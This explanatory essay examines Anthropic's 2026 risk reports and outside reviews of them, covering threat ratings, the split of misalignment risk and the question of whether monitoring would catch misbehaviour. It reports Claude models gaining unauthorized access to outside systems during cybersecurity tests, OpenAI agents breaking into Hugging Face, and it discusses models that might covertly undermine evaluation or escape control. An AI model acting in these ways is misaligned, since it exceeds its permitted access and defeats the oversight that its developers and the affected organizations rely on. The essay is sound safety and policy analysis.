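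The explanations in step 7 should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "We rated the overall risk as high, although each part is moderate, because one undetected capability would make three of them worse", rather than "The overall picture is reassuring". The ministry should also keep a list of departures from the default rule. If 18 of the last 20 made the verdict milder, either the rule is too strict or the assessors have been making exceptions too readily.

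## A worked case: Anthropic's 2026 risk reports and their reviewers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rates the catastrophic risk from its own systems in words such as "low" and gives no overall probability. It published two full risk reports in 2026, in February and August, and outside reviewers have examined parts of both.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risk, took effect on 24 February and requires the reports. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and the protections each required, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't provide them in time. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic reasons that if one careful developer paused while others carried on,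 the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months on its released models and any internal model that could pose significant further risks. In it, Anthropic must explain how the models' abilities, the possible threats and the protections relate to one another, and how it decided whether to continue.

Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the risk of the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It deliberately doesn't use the thresholds in laws such as California's. A model could therefore pose a "low" catastrophic risk in Anthropic's sense and still be quite likely to contribute to $1 billion in damage.

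### The February ratings

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time. It covers four threat models, or descriptions of how an AI system might contribute to a catastrophe.

| Threat | What might happen | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | A model with powerful access inside an organization tampers with its systems or decisions and makes a later catastrophe more likely | Very low but not negligible |
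| Automated research | AI speeds up research so much that it upsets the balance of power or, if the AI has dangerous goals, does harm itself | Very low |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Individuals or small groups with few resources obtain them | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical and biological weapons | Better-resourced teams make weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

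For each threat, Anthropic considers both the marginal risk from its own systems and the industry-wide risk, which is what the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices.

A company's marginal risk can be much smaller than the risk from the industry as a whole. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models, and attackers' access to at least one of them raises the yearly chance of a biological catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. If one company withdrew its model, the attackers would use another, so each company's marginal risk is close to zero. All five could honestly report almost no marginal risk, even though the industry adds 0.5 points. Assessing both levels prevents a company from using its competitors' models to dismiss the risk it contributes to.

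Anthropic also described what would change its view of the risk of sabotage. It would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if people closely reviewed everything a model did and the model couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks. It would consider such sabotage highly plausible if models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. An outsider can track how much unsupervised work the models do and ask for a new rating if the amount grows.

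### From low risks to a favourable verdict

In the summary of its findings, Anthropic believes that its continued development and release of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test", because the four ratings indicate low risk and the work keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. It gives no figure there for either the risks or the benefits.

A low probability doesn't imply a low cost when the possible loss is very large. A footnote in the sabotage section provides a rough scale, since Anthropic gives priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. Suppose that likelihood is otherwise 2%, so that the sabotage raises it to 3%, and suppose there is a 1% chance of such sabotage. The added risk is

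0.01 × 1 percentage point = 0.01 percentage points.

For a loss of $100 trillion, the expected cost is $10 billion. If the chance of sabotage is 0.01%, which someone might equally call "very low", the expected cost is $100 million. A reader can't tell from the rating alone whether the benefits have to exceed $100 million or $10 billion, and the other three threats add to the cost.

The February report has about four pages on benefits, under three headings: especially beneficial uses of AI, making safer practices practical for the industry, and informing the world about AI. The section that makes the final determination takes up less than a page of the report, which is more than a hundred pages long. Some of these benefits are real but hard to measure, such as research that other companies copy. Most of them also depend on what would happen without Anthropic. The world would lose little from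 Anthropic's absence if other companies did the same safety work, but it might lose a great deal if they raced ahead with weaker protections. The argument depends mainly on this comparison between the world with and without Anthropic, and ratings of how dangerous Claude is can't settle it.

To compare risks and benefits fairly, a company that counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals would cause anyway should also count only the benefits its rivals wouldn't have provided.

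Finally, showing that benefits exceed costs doesn't show that the company chose the best option. Suppose releasing a model now brings $50 billion in benefits at an expected cost of $10 billion, for a net gain of $40 billion. Releasing it two months later, after more tests, brings $48 billion in benefits at an expected cost of $5 billion, for a net gain of $43 billion. Both options produce a net gain, but waiting produces a larger one. The February conclusion therefore bears more on whether Anthropic should exist as a leading AI company than on whether it should have released a particular model when it did.

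### A rating without enough evidence behind it

METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed the section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about their use of the model. METR thought the results were little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the survey was poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

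A small survey can miss a view that many employees hold. If 18% of all employees thought the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 15 would include none of them about one time in twenty. Even a much larger survey would only measure what employees believe about the model, which may differ from what it can do.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on AI that could fully automate research. AI could speed research up substantially before reaching that point, and this might be dangerous too.

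METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had only had the report to go on. But it accepted that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Someone who checked only whether the rating was correct would have approved the section despite its weak argument. This matters for the next assessment because the same argument may give the wrong answer for a more capable model.

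Anthropic prepared changes to the section, and METR updated its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* to take the expected changes into account. METR still found the support inadequate.

METR had recommended better surveys and other kinds of evidence that would give earlier warning. By August, Anthropic had some evidence of this kind. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition by the blogger thezvi, describes a test that measures how many of the company's past technical problems a model can diagnose, excluding those that an earlier model solved reliably. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. That threshold is a judgement, but a reviewer can ask for the reasons behind it and check whether the next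 model has passed it.

### How the August report divides misalignment risk

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains a more formal argument about misalignment, which roughly means a model doing something its developers would find unethical or unacceptable if they fully understood it. Honest mistakes don't count. The argument covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, and concerns the total catastrophic harm to expect from misalignment after allowing for Anthropic's protections. Anthropic first splits this into three parts:

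total risk = covered risk + uncovered risk + deliberately engineered risk.

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises by itself in training and does harm through one of eight listed pathways. The pathways broadly involve interfering with safety research, influencing later models, escaping control, and interfering with other AI companies or governments. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises by itself but does harm in some other way. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose.

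Anthropic then divides covered risk into three kinds of misalignment:

- Known misalignment, which Anthropic has reason to think its models have.
- Unknown pervasive misalignment, which would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so that training or tests should reveal it.
- Unknown context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in situations narrow enough for tests to miss.

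The last two categories include only misalignment severe enough to contribute to one of the eight pathways. For each of the three kinds,

risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents.

Anthropic gives most of these terms a rating in words and defends the ratings in a series of numbered claims.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
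|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

The missing rating could matter a great deal. Suppose known misalignment is certain and would do 1 unit of harm, a fifth of which nobody prevents, so that it contributes 0.2 units. If unknown pervasive misalignment has a probability of only 0.1% and 40% of its harm gets through, it contributes just as much if it would do 500 units of harm, since

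0.001 × 500 × 0.4 = 0.2.

An AI system that has bad intentions in nearly everything it does might easily be more than 500 times as harmful as one that sometimes breaks rules to finish a task. The argument that the risk from such a system is low therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that this kind of misalignment is very improbable.

Thezvi regards formulas like these as accounting identities, true by definition but of doubtful use because nobody knows how to measure the terms. This is right about the arithmetic, since nobody can calculate "very low" times an unrated harm times "somewhat low". But the formulas do make it much easier to see what Anthropic has left out, including a rating for the harm.

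They also show where the terms depend on each other. As thezvi points out, if Anthropic has failed to detect pervasive misalignment in a model, people are unlikely to prevent harm from it. Anthropic claims only that such harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated, which allows for this to some extent but may still be too optimistic.

### The claim the others depend on

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning they probably couldn't deliberately undermine the methods Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. In several later claims, Anthropic argues that a problem is unlikely because nobody has seen it. This argument works only if the problem would have been visible.

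Imagine an assessor who thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a severe hidden fault. If the fault exists, tests and monitoring would reveal it 95% of the time. After a clean record, her belief in the fault falls to

(0.1 × 0.05) ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9) ≈ 0.6%.

If the model hides the fault well enough that she would see it only 20% of the time, the same clean record lowers her belief only to about 8%. If she is 90% sure that the model can't hide it, her belief falls to about 1.4%, more than twice what it would be if she were certain. A modest doubt about Claim 1 therefore has a large effect on everything that follows from it. The first limitation Anthropic lists in its analysis is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. According to thezvi, Anthropic also acknowledges that many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

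METR had raised a similar doubt a year earlier. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for the later reports, rated the risk from the company's models as very low but not fully negligible. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low. Its main disagreement was that Claude Opus 4 might be doing a significant amount of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests did not make obvious. METR considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 had limited abilities, a reason that becomes weaker as models become more capable.

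Another assumption is that Anthropic would notice if a model misbehaved openly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. It found the fourth, which happened in January, only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts.

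A letter to Anthropic from US Representative Casar's office notes that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter also says that nothing in Anthropic's account suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

This is weak evidence against Claim 1, because the models hadn't hidden anything and investigators could read what they had done. It is stronger evidence against the claim that Anthropic would catch harmful behaviour in time. The incidents don't refute that claim, because it is mainly about models working inside the company, not tests run with an outside partner, but they make it harder to accept on trust.

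Anthropic's argument for the claim has four steps. A model that tried to do serious harm would probably have to make several attempts, many of these would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitors would detect at least one, and staff would then stop the harm. If the monitors have a 20% chance of catching each of ten attempts, and the chances are independent, they catch at least one 89% of the time. But if there is a 30% chance that no monitor covers the activity, the overall figure can't be higher than 70%, however many attempts the model makes. The first search missed the January incident for this reason. It didn't include the relevant transcripts, so reading the others more carefully wouldn't have revealed the incident.

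Anthropic later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and Anthropic found no further cases of similar severity. This is a much stronger reason for confidence than the earlier lack of reports, although it relies on one Claude model to detect what others did.

### Why the verdict was "low"

Anthropic concluded from its claims about the three kinds of misalignment that covered risk was very low. It nevertheless rated the overall risk as "low", one step higher than in February. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it was less certain because of the cybersecurity incidents, according to both thezvi and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

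Raising the rating is sensible, because an argument that a risk is tiny may be wrong. Anthropic was also right to include the incidents. It could have left them for the next edition, since the report covers events up to 15 July and Anthropic began its review of them eight days later.

But the extra caution wasn't needed to reach "low". Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low, and thezvi points out that the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. So if the engineered risk is low rather than very low, the total is at least low.

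The total might be higher still, since Anthropic also considers uncovered risk low, and several low risks can add up to more than a low risk. The overall rating follows from the parts only if their sum is within the limit for "low", and readers can't check this without knowing what the ratings mean.

Anthropic's own wording has varied. In April, it rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models. In June, the system card published with Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stated that Anthropic's assessment "remains that risk is low".

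| Date | Rating of sabotage or misalignment risk |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Still low |
| August 2026 | Low, raised from very low |
| September 2026 | Low rather than very low |

If the risk was already low in June, Anthropic couldn't have raised its rating from very low to low in August. The most likely explanation is that "low" was used loosely in June, to include "very low". METR used the word in much the same way in 2025, when it agreed with a rating of "very low" by calling the risk "low". The September entry comes from the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, in which Anthropic again attributes the change to the incidents.

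Outsiders have the same difficulty. thezvi thinks a near-term catastrophe is clearly unlikely but would be inclined to call the risk "medium". This may be a real disagreement with Anthropic or only a different use of the word. Anthropic could settle the question by giving a probability range for each rating, or by stating what it would do differently at each one.

So far, the consequences of a higher rating are hard to see. Axios reported that Anthropic didn't plan to release Model 2 but wasn't slowing development broadly. Model 2 may be too dangerous to release, or it may specialize in internal work, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the move from "very low" to "low" affected the decision not to release it.

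### Whether the eight pathways are enough

Claim 7, that Anthropic's analysis of the threats is sufficient, has to cover every danger that isn't on the list, and thezvi rejects it. Showing that eight dangers are under control is weak evidence about the others if people chose the eight and then worked out how to deal with them. It would be stronger evidence if the eight were like exam questions the company hadn't seen in advance.

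OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and in thezvi's view much of the damage in the events around the break-in, including damage to OpenAI's own training process, was incidental to what the systems were trying to do. By contrast, most of the pathways on Anthropic's list involve something closer to deliberate sabotage. The list may therefore be weakest on harms that no human or AI particularly wants.

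The February definition of sabotage explicitly included AI systems that raised the risk of catastrophe through innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, while the August definition of misalignment excludes honest mistakes. Anthropic also revised its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons between the two reports, and version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect only a week before the August cut-off date. Any comparison of the February and August ratings has to allow for these changes. The misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" even though the definition had become narrower, so Anthropic's concern may have increased more than the ratings suggest.

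Nobody can prove that a list of dangers is complete, but an assessor can test it. She could ask a second team to write its own list without seeing the first. Suppose the first team has 8 pathways, the second has 10, and 6 appear on both. The second team found 6 of the first team's 8, or three-quarters. If it found the same share of all the pathways that exist, the total is

10 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 13.

The two lists contain 12 different pathways between them, so about one is missing from both. If only 4 appeared on both lists, the estimated total would be 20, and six would be missing from the combined list of 14. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It will usually underestimate the number of AI risk pathways, because two teams with similar training tend to overlook the same things. Still, a small overlap would be good evidence that Anthropic's list is too short.

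### What reviewers could and couldn't check

The August argument gives reviewers much more to evaluate than a single probability would. Reviewing the claims one at a time, thezvi thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now and accepts that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. thezvi objects mainly to the claims that harm would be prevented and that the pathways are sufficient. Anthropic can respond to these objections with better monitoring and a second list of threats. If Anthropic had estimated the risk at 1% and a critic had said only that it was 5%, it would be much less clear how to respond.

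Even so, thezvi had expected stronger arguments and came away slightly more worried about misalignment. A company has every reason to present its best case, so a weak one raises doubt about whether a better one exists. But a company may leave out some of its evidence to protect security or commercial secrets.

The reports also contain information that hurts the company. In April, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and wrote that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models." The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the August report's disclosure that, for eleven months, the filters that should block dangerous biological requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. In August, Anthropic also raised its risk rating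 for biological and chemical weapons from "very low" in February to "low".

An external reviewer couldn't have discovered that gap by reading the February report. A review of the text can show whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but not whether the filters were on. For its review of the automated-research section, METR received additional unpublished material from Anthropic. METR had less to work with in August. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied only on the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, and describe their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It made no redactions, and METR didn't change any of its conclusions during the process, but readers couldn't have seen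 a review that Anthropic had vetoed.

Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, has been able to request an external review and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). It had not requested one when the August report came out. Anthropic has since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect METR's future reviews to take place on different terms. With access to the company's systems, a reviewer could pick a sample of exchanges, check whether the filters had been running, and compare the result with the report's claims.
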